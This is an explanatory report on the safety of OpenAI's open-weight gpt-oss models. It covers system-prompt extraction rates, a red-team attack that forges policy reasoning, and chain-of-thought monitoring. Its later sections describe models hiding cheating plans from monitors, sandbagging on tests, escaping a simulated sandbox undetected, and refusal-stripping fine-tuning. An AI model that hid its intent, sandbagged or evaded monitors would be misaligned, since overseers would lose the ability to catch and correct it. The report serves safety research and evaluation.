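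The models do worst on the instruction hierarchy. In one test, a user tries to extract the text of the system message. gpt-oss-120b revealed it in 16.8% of cases and o4-mini in 0.7%. In another, the user tries to make the model say "access granted", which the system message forbids unless a secret condition is met. This worked 22% of the time on gpt-oss-120b, 36% on gpt-oss-20b and about 8% on o4-mini. OpenAI says it doesn't know why its open models do worse. gpt-oss-120b is much better at protecting phrases and passwords that a developer has told it to withhold, and roughly matches or beats o4-mini there. gpt-oss-20b, which more people can run because it is smaller, reveals the protected phrases about a third of the time.

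Of the weaknesses in the table, this one matters most to people who build products on gpt-oss. A written instruction is the easiest guardrail to add. Someone who runs a homework helper, for example, can tell the model to stick to schoolwork without needing training data or extra software. If a user can get the model to ignore that instruction, the developer has to build a safeguard outside the model or accept the failures. OpenAI similarly warned that developers may be less able to stop jailbreaks of gpt-oss with a system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini.

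OpenAI suggests that developers can fine-tune the models to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. This is an advantage of having the weights, but fine-tuning takes skill and examples of attacks, and a small developer is likely to get those examples only after the attacks have worked.

### Who could rebuild the outer layers

The two-stage biology monitor around ChatGPT agent checks the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answers. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor's fast classifier caught 96.0% of biology content. On examples chosen to be difficult, its slower reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous ones, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless.

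ChatGPT agent gave an unsafe answer to 12.1% of the hard prompts that OpenAI's biology testers wrote. If the monitor missed 16.2% of those answers, roughly 2% of the prompts would still produce an unsafe answer that reached the user. The true figure is probably higher, because the two rates come from different test sets and a prompt that gets past the model's training may also get past the monitor. Even so, the monitor would block most of the unsafe answers that remain after training.

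OpenAI doesn't serve gpt-oss through ChatGPT or its API, so it runs none of these checks on the models. The table shows who could run them.

| Layer around ChatGPT agent | Who could supply it for gpt-oss | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and reasoning monitor on all traffic | Host or developer | Needs a detailed policy and, in biology, expert help |
| Bans and checks for repeat offenders | Host, or a developer whose users have accounts | A banned user can download the weights |
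| Expert review and reports to the police | Host or developer | Covers only the traffic they can see |
| Fixes for newly found jailbreaks | Host or developer, with new filters or fine-tuning | Each has to hear of the problem and act |
| Blocked websites and confirmation before purchases or emails | Developer | Each developer has to build them |
| Less restricted version for vetted users only | Nobody | Anyone can make a less restricted version |
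| Security around the anti-refusal version | Nobody | Anyone with the weights can make a copy |

Hosting companies are best placed to replace OpenAI's controls. Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's AWS, Together AI, Fireworks and several others offered the models from the start. They see traffic from many customers, can close accounts and can update a filter for everyone at once. But neither the licence nor the OpenAI usage policy for gpt-oss requires them to do any of this. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent forbid users to bypass its protective measures, but the gpt-oss policy has no such clause.

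Access rules are the hardest safeguard to replace. OpenAI was building a programme to give vetted researchers in areas such as biodefence a version of ChatGPT agent that answers more biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses, while still refusing to help with weapons. This makes sense only if others can't get the less restricted version. Neither legitimate biologists nor attackers have to apply for access to gpt-oss.

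### The red-teaming contest

At launch, OpenAI announced a contest that served some of the same purpose as its bug bounty for ChatGPT agent. Infosecurity Magazine reported that participants looked for new safety problems in gpt-oss-20b on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Judges from OpenAI and other leading labs would choose the winners. OpenAI promised to publish a report and a set of test cases based on the confirmed findings, which developers could use to check their own products.

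The contest drew more than 5,900 participants, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by MCML, a German research centre whose members took part. Participants made over 600 submissions. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, announced that the judges had named its entry one of ten winners. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes a closing symposium where fifteen teams presented their work.

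One of those projects targeted both deliberative alignment and the instruction hierarchy. Charles Ye and a partner whom Durner names as Jasmine C. added invented reasoning about an invented policy to the user's message, and the model treated it as grounds for answering. To find out why, they trained a classifier to identify the role of a piece of text from the model's internal activity. The classifier labelled the forged passage as the model's own reasoning about policy, so the model had apparently mistaken the user's text for its own thinking. This may help explain the low hierarchy scores, although the other cases may have different causes. The attack also worked on o4-mini.

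The MCML team also studied weaknesses in safety mechanisms that rely on reasoning, and presented its findings as a step towards safety training that doesn't depend on the chat template, the fixed layout of messages. That dependence is a particular problem for an open-weight model because whoever runs it controls the layout. Durner reported ways around refusals that exploit social context, as well as leaks of documents that a developer had given the model for reference. He also reported sandbagging, in which a model that recognises a test deliberately does worse on it. He mentions this result only in a summary of his talk, so it should be checked before anyone relies on it.

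Weedon (2025) noted in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the contest rewarded previously unidentified vulnerabilities. That is a good way to find new attacks, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary ones work. The contest also used only the smaller model, while OpenAI ran its Preparedness tests on the larger one.

The contest came too late to change gpt-oss, but OpenAI can use the findings to train later models and can fix the same weakness in o4-mini, which it hosts. Developers who learn about a problem can add their own protection, though attackers may also learn about it.

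### gpt-oss-safeguard

On 29 October 2025, twelve weeks after the gpt-oss release, OpenAI released a tool for one of the missing layers. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models, fine-tuned from the two gpt-oss models, that judge content instead of chatting with users. A developer gives the model a written policy and a piece of text, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas a conventional classifier would need retraining.

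The method comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. Safety Reasoner is one of the safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, so the release gave outsiders something close to a component that OpenAI relies on. Developers have to supply their own policy, however, so they don't get OpenAI's judgement about what to allow. A games forum can easily write a rule about cheating, but few developers could write a good one about which laboratory advice is dangerous.

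OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the new models compares them with gpt-5-thinking, Safety Reasoner and the original gpt-oss models. In the main test, a model had to apply several policies to the same text, and its answer counted as correct only if it got every policy right. The other two tests used F1 scores, which penalise both missed violations and false alarms.

| Model | Several policies at once (%) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1, %) | ToxicChat (F1, %) |
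|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The extra training clearly helped when the models had to apply several policies at once. The larger safeguard model gained almost 14 points over gpt-oss-120b on this task, though it still got at least one policy wrong more than half the time. On the two public datasets it gained less than three points, so a developer with one simple policy might do nearly as well with ordinary gpt-oss. The smaller safeguard model is about as good as the larger one on those datasets, which helps anyone who has to check a lot of text cheaply.

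There is little outside evidence so far. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b against jailbreaks, using a policy based on the 14 hazard categories of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The model did better than Llama Guard but worse than the paper's own method. The researchers had an interest in a result favoring their own method, and they also used Llama Guard to score the answers.

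OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from a policy, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. It limits both by using small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner checks, and by sometimes letting an answer go out while the check is still running. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing. Many small developers won't want to devote that much computing to it. Later research may reduce the amount needed. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier that reasons in its internal numerical state instead of writing its reasoning out, and uses between 82 and 167 times fewer reasoning tokens.

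The safeguard models also inherited the weak instruction hierarchy, and they do worse than the originals in most of the tests. The larger one resisted hijacking in 72.8% of cases and the smaller one in 51.2%. OpenAI considers this less important because it recommends the models for internal use, not for conversations with the public. But a safety classifier reads text written by the people it is supposed to check, and some of them will include instructions to the classifier. OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting, so they don't measure that risk directly. Developers would need to test for it themselves before putting gpt-oss-safeguard between their users and an unfiltered model.

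## The unrestricted chain of thought

The safeguards described so far apply to gpt-oss's answers. The models also write a chain of thought before each answer, and OpenAI chose not to train that text to look safe. It hoped this would let developers check the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. As a result, the reasoning can contain things no developer would want a user to see.

### Why OpenAI hides the reasoning of its closed models

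OpenAI has kept raw reasoning from users since September 2024, when it released its reasoning model o1. Instead, o1 users saw a summary written by a model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that OpenAI wanted to "read the mind" of the model, for instance to catch it manipulating a user. This required letting the model write its reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to follow policies or please users. But OpenAI also didn't want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought. It listed user experience and competitive advantage among its other reasons for hiding it.

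In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their models on its reasoning text. As a developer who builds on language models, he was unhappy with the decision to hide that text. OpenAI conceded that the decision had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them partly by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer.

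The raw chain of thought does leave OpenAI's servers in encrypted form. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains that the programming interfaces for reasoning models send the developer's software an encrypted copy of the whole text, which the developer can't read.

None of this can work for a model that people download. Ronacher, a software developer, points out that reasoning traces "really are just text", which the model writes into a scratchpad before its final answer. Someone who runs gpt-oss generates that text on their own machine and can delete any code that hides it. OpenAI could have released models that reason less, but those models would have been much weaker. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b scores 50.4% on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems at its lowest reasoning setting and 92.5% at its highest.

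By releasing the weights, OpenAI also gave up any competitive advantage from keeping these models' reasoning secret. Anyone can generate as much of this reasoning as they like, and the Apache licence doesn't stop them from training another model on it.

### Why OpenAI did not penalise "bad thoughts"

OpenAI's argument begins with its own research on models that cheat. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025), researchers used one language model to monitor the reasoning of another. The monitor caught models subverting the tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. The researchers then tried penalising a model in training whenever the monitor found a bad intention in its reasoning. Most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models learned to hide their intent.

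Suppose a model earns one point when its code passes the tests and loses one point when the monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. Honest attempts at a hard task pass three times in ten, so they earn 0.3 points on average. A model that writes down its plan and then cheats earns nothing, because the penalty cancels the point. A model that writes innocent-looking reasoning and then cheats keeps the full point, so training favours this behaviour over the other two. Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating earn one point, and the model gains nothing by hiding its plan.

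Leaving out the penalty therefore keeps a model's cheating easier to see but doesn't stop it. This helps only if someone reads the chain of thought and responds, for example by fixing the tests or blocking the action.

OpenAI also relied on a position paper it had published with other laboratories three weeks before the gpt-oss release. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that reading a model's reasoning is a promising way to catch an intention to misbehave, though some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed. They recommended using it alongside existing safety methods. They thought the ability to monitor reasoning might be fragile, so they asked developers to consider how training decisions would affect it.

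OpenAI cites both works in the gpt-oss card and concludes that it should put no "direct optimization pressure" on the chain of thought of either model. It accepts that the resulting reasoning can contain false statements and language that breaks its safety policies. Developers should therefore filter, moderate or summarise the chain of thought before showing it to users.

The warning about false statements is plausible. Without browsing, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78.2% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b to 91.4%. The questions are hard enough that o4-mini got 75.0% wrong. These figures are for answers, but the same weights produce the reasoning, which can also include guesses that the model later drops.

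The argument seems sound to the extent that the March study's result holds for other models. But it leaves developers with work that OpenAI did itself for o1. OpenAI monitored o1's raw text and wrote the summaries, while each developer using gpt-oss has to do both jobs. A developer who does neither gets the risks of unfiltered reasoning with no benefit from it. The decision can help honest operators notice that a model or one of its users is misbehaving, but it does nothing against a hostile operator.

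### One request in the harmony format

The harmony format separates reasoning from answers by sorting messages into three channels. Analysis is for the chain of thought, commentary is mostly for tool calls and their results, and final is for the answer. The channels are only labels in the text, so the software around the model has to read them and decide what to display.

OpenAI's documentation for the harmony software includes a sample conversation in which the developer tells the model to always respond in riddles and gives it two functions, one that finds the user's location and one that looks up the current weather. The user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The sample stops there, but a response could run as follows (the details are invented).

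| Step | Channel | What the text contains | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis | "SF" probably means San Francisco; the developer wants a riddle; the weather function is the right one | The developer or a monitor |
| 2 | Commentary | A call to the weather function for San Francisco | The developer's software |
| 3 | Commentary (the function's result) | 14 degrees and fog | The model |
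| 4 | Analysis | Several possible clues for "fog", including one that is too easy | The developer or a monitor |
| 5 | Final | A riddle about fog | The user |

An application that prints everything would show the user the developer's instruction, the name of an internal function and the solution to the riddle before the riddle itself. This is harmless for a weather app but would be worse if the developer's message contained a password or confidential business rules.

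OpenAI's launch post gives a sharper example. A developer forbids the model to say "5" in any form and tells it to use a random decimal between 4 and 5 instead. When the user asks it to count to five, the model answers with 1, 2, 3, 4 "and then about 4.9", but it repeatedly uses the forbidden word in its reasoning while working out how to avoid it. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-120b follows such instructions reliably in its output but "will often explicitly disobey instructions in its CoT".

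In the model card's tests, gpt-oss-120b never revealed a password that a developer had told it to protect. But OpenAI describes the test as covering what the model outputs to the user, and warns that the reasoning may include information the model was instructed to leave out of its answer. The perfect score presumably holds only for applications that hide the reasoning from users.

The commentary channel can contain both function calls and "preambles", short messages in which the model tells the user which tools it is about to call. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a discussion on the Hugging Face page for gpt-oss-120b, quotes OpenAI's guide as saying that users are supposed to see preambles. Displaying only the final channel omits them, while displaying all commentary also shows function calls. The discussion also lists places where the message template on that page departed from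 the guide, mostly in the handling of tools, so a developer who followed the official files could still show or hide the wrong text.

Companies that host gpt-oss can separate the reasoning from the answer for their customers. Cerebras, for example, offers three settings, which return the reasoning separately, mixed in with the answer, or not at all. In the mixed setting, nothing marks where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, so developers can't reliably remove the reasoning afterwards.

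OpenAI tells developers to delete the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation before the model continues, because the models perform best that way. This also complicates monitoring, since a developer who wants to investigate an incident later has to save the deleted reasoning separately.

### Whether OpenAI really put no pressure on the reasoning

OpenAI says in the model card that it put no "direct optimization pressure" on the chain of thought, and in the launch post that it used no "direct supervision" on it. But the launch post also describes a supervised fine-tuning stage, in which a model learns by imitating examples. According to the card, OpenAI taught the models to refuse using deliberative alignment, a method in which the examples include reasoning.

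*Deliberative Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the method. The researchers first give a model a safety policy with a user's prompt and have it reason about the policy before answering. A grading model, also given the policy, reads the reasoning and the answer and helps select good examples. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer, so it learns to recall the policy on its own.

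In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the grader scores the answer against the policy without access to the reasoning, because Guan and colleagues wanted to avoid encouraging deceptive chains of thought.

If OpenAI used this recipe for gpt-oss, its claim is accurate for reinforcement learning but not for the supervised stage, because training a model to reproduce approved reasoning is direct supervision in the usual sense. OpenAI may mean something narrower, such as that it never rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't explain this in the card. The same tension appears in the o1 announcement, where OpenAI says in one passage that it integrated its policies into the chain of thought and in another that it cannot train "any policy compliance" onto it.

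The supervised stage is probably less harmful than a penalty would be, because imitation doesn't reward a model for concealing a plan, which was the problem in the March study. But a model trained on many examples of consulting the policy and then refusing may reproduce that pattern even when something else determines its answer. For anyone monitoring gpt-oss, a mention of policy therefore isn't proof that the policy determined the answer.

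Reinforcement learning can also change a model's reasoning when only its answers are graded. When an answer scores well, training makes the whole attempt more likely, including the reasoning that led to it. If reasoning that explores a forbidden idea leads to forbidden answers more often than other reasoning does, penalizing those answers will also make that reasoning rarer. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers, so a model that learns cautious wording for its answers may begin to use it in its reasoning.

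The size of these effects is uncertain. They should be weaker than the effect of a direct penalty, since a model gains nothing by hiding a plan from a grader that can't read its reasoning. OpenAI's example of the forbidden number also suggests that the training left gpt-oss fairly free to write things in its reasoning that it would keep out of an answer. But a trivial rule about a number is a weak test, because cautious habits would more likely show up on the dangerous subjects that safety training covers.

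OpenAI has since broken its own rule by accident. An automated check found that it had graded the chain of thought in some reinforcement learning runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI saw no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about those models.

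OpenAI did not name gpt-oss among the affected models, but the episode is a reason to read the card's statement as an account of what OpenAI intended and believed it had done. Outsiders can't check the statement directly, because the weights contain no record of what a grader saw during training.

The statement covers the models only as released. A company that fine-tunes gpt-oss for customer service might reasonably decide to penalise rude or alarming reasoning, especially if it plans to show the reasoning to customers. This could produce the concealment that OpenAI tried to avoid. Neither the licence nor the usage policy forbids such training, and the card doesn't tell developers to avoid it.

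### What people have found in the reasoning

OpenAI doesn't report in the card how often the models' reasoning breaks its policies. The refusal and jailbreak tests cover the models' outputs and include no separate score for the chain of thought. A developer who reads the warning can't tell whether one request in ten or one in ten thousand will produce unsuitable content. OpenAI says it left the reasoning unrestricted to allow monitoring, but it doesn't report how often a monitor reading the reasoning would catch misbehaviour.

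The published examples and the red-teaming contest show some habits of the chain of thought, such as checking rules. In the example with the forbidden number, the user later asks what "chive" becomes if "f" replaces "ch". The model works out the answer, rereads the developer's rule, considers whether it covers the written word "five", and decides that it probably does. The reasoning shows that the model had worked out the word and was following an instruction, whereas someone who saw only the evasive answer might think it couldn't spell.

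Users can exploit this habit, as Charles Ye and his partner did by forging policy reasoning in the contest. Access to raw reasoning makes such forgeries easier to write, because an attacker can copy the style of thousands of genuine examples. Secrecy would not have been much of a defence, though, since the same attack worked on o4-mini, whose reasoning OpenAI hides.

The reasoning is legible but unpleasant to read. Ronacher describes the traces of open-weight models as long and confusing, and says the gpt-oss text in particular "sounds really funny". In OpenAI's counting example, some sentences break off or run two thoughts together, but a patient reader can still follow them. Length is a bigger obstacle, because on hard problems the models write more than any person will read. In practice, the monitor therefore has to be another model, which adds expense and can make mistakes of its own.

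It is harder to tell whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. OpenAI's example is mostly reassuring, since the model tries out several decimals, settles on 4.73, and gives 4.73 in its answer. But the answer also describes the number as "just under six", while every draft in the reasoning says "just under five" or "just below five". The slip is trivial, but a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed it, even in an example OpenAI picked for publication.

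Better measurements became possible after the release, when OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced tests for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. It also examined how the results change with longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more pre-training. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that monitors do better when they can ask the model follow-up questions and read the reasoning behind its replies. This would be easy to try with gpt-oss, since the operator controls the model and sees everything it writes.

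OpenAI later published much of the test data and code, though some of the tests rely on private or restricted data. It also added results to the existing system cards for o3, GPT-5 Thinking and two later models. It left out the two gpt-oss models, the only ones of the six whose raw reasoning the public can read. Outsiders can run the public tests on gpt-oss themselves, but OpenAI could have run the tests with little effort, and the results would have helped developers decide how far to rely on a monitor.

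### How far people trust monitoring in late 2026

OpenAI now routinely monitors models' reasoning as part of its safety work, alongside safety training, behavioural tests and automated code review. The main doubt is whether monitoring will keep working as models improve. It fails if a model can do the important thinking without writing it down, or can control what it writes well enough to leave out the incriminating parts.

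OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that models are bad at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. OpenAI finds some reassurance in this, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request should also struggle to shape it to deceive a monitor. By that standard, gpt-oss-120b's failure to keep a forbidden number out of its reasoning is a good sign. OpenAI cautions that low control doesn't by itself guarantee that monitoring will work.

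The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has become more worried about overseeing AI systems during 2026. In May, its report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could degrade. By December, the institute had measurements from its pre-release tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

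The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported the institute's main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Researchers tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing down their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. Recent models are also better than older ones at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

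The researchers told the models what to omit, and AISI gives no figure for how often models omit reasoning unprompted, so these results don't show that models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. The mathematics result seems more serious because it doesn't depend on an intention to deceive. If a model can do work that takes a student 40 minutes without writing anything down, it could also work out a short plan to cheat, and a monitor would find nothing in the reasoning to flag.

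Another experiment tested a monitor that reads only actions. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every attempt when escaping required the most complex series of actions.

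This monitor couldn't read the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't directly test the value of the chain of thought. If anything, it supports keeping reasoning readable, because monitoring actions alone has become less reliable. But one method doesn't always catch what the other misses. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

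AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one model to review another's actions and reasoning. Developers can do the same with gpt-oss, and may find it easier than with the newest models. gpt-oss dates from 2025 and depends heavily on written reasoning, as its mathematics scores at the lowest setting show, so it can probably do much less work than GPT-6 Astra without writing it out.

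That also limits what researchers can learn from gpt-oss. It is convenient for developing monitors because researchers can read and edit its reasoning and examine its internal activity at the same time. But a monitor that works well on gpt-oss may fail on a newer model that needs to write down less of its reasoning. Researchers outside the laboratories usually can't check this on newer closed models, because they can't read the raw reasoning.

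## How OpenAI built the maliciously fine-tuned versions

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI made dangerous versions of it to estimate what someone with malicious aims could do with the weights. It removed the model's refusals, trained it further in biology and hacking, and measured how capable it had become.

Refusal rates, which the developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 used to estimate possible harm, describe only the model as released. In tests by Wallace and colleagues, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b scored about zero on long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. A model that knew nothing about the subject would get the same score. After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b beat OpenAI's baseline for human experts on these questions.

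In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found the same problem in other models. They compared the dangerous capabilities of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without safeguards, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The difference grew with model size. That makes sense, since larger models have more knowledge to withhold when they refuse. The trend suggests that refusal rates will become more misleading as open models improve.

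### Where the idea came from

In the model card, OpenAI justifies its approach by quoting a comment it sent on 27 March 2024 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department (OpenAI, 2024). The NTIA had asked for views on open-weight models and noted that fine-tuning needed less and less computing power, which gave malicious actors an opportunity. OpenAI answered that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning.

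OpenAI was already doing some of this when it wrote the comment. In the sentence right after the card's quotation, the company said it did "some modification-testing" and pointed to a biology study it had published two months before. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet for the tasks, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered risky biology questions without refusing.

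That research version was a forerunner of the anti-refusal version of gpt-oss. But participants used GPT-4 without browsing or other tools, and OpenAI acknowledged that tools could have made the model noticeably more useful. For gpt-oss, the company added browsing and further training in the dangerous subjects.

Outsiders had fine-tuned an OpenAI model to test for misuse even earlier, in 2019. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between stages left time to analyse risks and benefits. In August 2019, OpenAI announced that four research organisations would analyse the full-size model before its release. One of its partners, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on four ideologies (white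 supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that they could write propaganda for each. OpenAI reported this finding that November in its post releasing the largest GPT-2, and added that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The Middlebury researchers asked whether extremists could misuse GPT-2 at all, and their findings did not stop OpenAI from releasing it. With gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that people would modify the model and asked how capable it could become. Answering that question requires a much stronger attempt at modification, because a weak one would make the model look safe even if it wasn't.

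### The simulated attacker

A "reasonable range" of modifications depends on who is making them. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning and access to strong reinforcement learning infrastructure. This attacker could collect training data in the harmful subject and had a large computing budget (for example, seven figures in US dollars). They assumed the attacker lacked the expertise and computing power to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of additional post-training.

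According to the model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A seven-figure budget could therefore buy anywhere from about a quarter of that computing time to more than twice as much. An attacker near the top of that range could pay for the whole run, although Wallace and colleagues assume the attacker could not. But the final run is only part of the cost of a model. OpenAI also had to pay for data, staff and failed experiments, so expertise is probably a bigger obstacle for the attacker than processor time.

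OpenAI's position had moved a long way since its comment to the NTIA, which argued that developers should assess catastrophic risk for models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but should not be expected to do so for much cheaper ones. By the same estimate, gpt-oss-120b would have been one of the cheaper models, judged only by the cost of its final training run.

Several kinds of people fall outside the definition of the attacker:

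- **Governments and companies that can train a comparable model themselves.** They have less to gain from gpt-oss, because they could build a model for the same purpose without any safety training to undo.
- **People with little money or technical skill.** They could not repeat OpenAI's training, but they could download a modified version if someone more capable published one.
- **People who mean no harm.** Wallace and colleagues note that training a model for ordinary science or security work can also increase its dangerous abilities, so a well-meaning developer might publish a riskier model without noticing.

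The second group matters most for biology, where OpenAI defines its High threshold by what a model can do for novices. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of the training data they used, so their results should overstate what a novice could achieve alone. The results also apply to a novice who downloads a version someone else fine-tuned, provided that person did no better than OpenAI.

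OpenAI gave the simulated attacker an outsider's budget, but also some advantages that a real attacker would lack. These were private datasets and the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. Wallace and colleagues don't say how much of the budget their runs used, so readers can't work out from the paper what a similar attack would cost.

### Why OpenAI used reinforcement learning

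OpenAI made each version mainly through incremental reinforcement learning, which means training an almost finished model for some additional steps. Earlier researchers had usually removed safeguards with supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model copy someone else's way of reasoning. Reinforcement learning lets the model improve through its own attempts. OpenAI says in the model card that its method adds new capabilities while preserving the model's reasoning behaviour. Preserving that behaviour matters a lot for gpt-oss, which does much worse on hard problems when it reasons less.

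Wallace and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning for hacking, training gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by an internal precursor of o3. They also had gpt-oss reword the examples, in case the other model's style was hindering training. Neither approach helped. This supports their choice of method in cybersecurity, but they report no such comparison for biology, where examples might help an attacker more because a task can depend on facts the model doesn't know.

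OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, so its researchers did not expect dramatic gains from any of this training and looked for improvements in specific dangerous subjects.

### Removing the refusals

OpenAI first built an anti-refusal version by giving the model unsafe prompts and rewarding answers that complied with them. This reverses the goal of the model's safety training.

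The model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and with modest tuning of the training settings it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Both results are necessary for a fair test, because a crude attack can make a model compliant but less capable, and its low scores would then make the release look safer than it was.

OpenAI tested the anti-refusal version separately in its biology and cybersecurity experiments, which helps to show where any gain in the other versions came from. For example, if the anti-refusal version does as well as one with extra biology training, the extra training added nothing and an attacker could skip it.

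### The biology version

OpenAI built the biology version from a model that still refused most dangerous questions, rather than from the finished anti-refusal version. It trained that model on a mix of anti-refusal data and biology material in a single run.

The model had a web browser throughout this training and could alternate between reasoning and searching before it answered. The released gpt-oss can already browse, but Wallace and colleagues trained the model to browse better because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on biology risk tests. To do this, they reused training data from Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports.

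Some of the biology material came from public question sets in biology and chemistry. Some was private, including a dataset on tacit knowledge (practical know-how people rarely write down) that OpenAI had made with Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI generated the rest by having o3 insert mistakes into laboratory procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. It chose this task because early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in procedures.

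Wallace and colleagues don't specify the reward for each dataset. When a question had a known answer or a procedure had a known mistake, the model was presumably rewarded for answering correctly. This reward is easy to calculate, but it trains a model to answer questions about biology, whereas an attacker would want help with a long practical project. In the card, OpenAI describes the aim as maximising capabilities "relevant to Preparedness benchmarks", which is accurate but somewhat narrower than maximising danger.

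The model improved substantially on many of the biology tests but remained behind o3 on nearly all of them. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. If they're right, the expert data contributed the least, though it would be the hardest part for an outsider to reproduce. An attacker with much less money than the one they simulated could then get most of the same benefit, because other people already publish uncensored versions of open models and OpenAI supplies basic browsing software with gpt-oss. More people could therefore come close to OpenAI's estimated worst case, although the estimate itself would not rise.

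### The cybersecurity version

For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, a type of exercise used in security competitions. Each one hides a piece of text, the flag, in a program or system, and the contestant has to find and exploit a weakness to reach it. Some challenges were at high-school level, some were at university level, and some had no difficulty rating. They covered areas such as cryptography, web applications and the analysis of compiled programs.

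The model worked in a terminal inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, with common security-testing tools installed. It could run a command and use the output to choose its next step. Wallace and colleagues again don't state the exact reward, but finding the correct flag is the obvious choice, since a program can check it.

The model could also browse the web, which gave it a way to cheat because the challenges were public and many had solutions online. Rewarding the model for using these would teach it to look up solutions instead of learning to hack. OpenAI used o3 to list the sites that held solutions or source code for each challenge, then blocked those sites. It also blocked any page that contained the flag or, in most cases, the name of the challenge. Wallace and colleagues saw no cheating through the browser.

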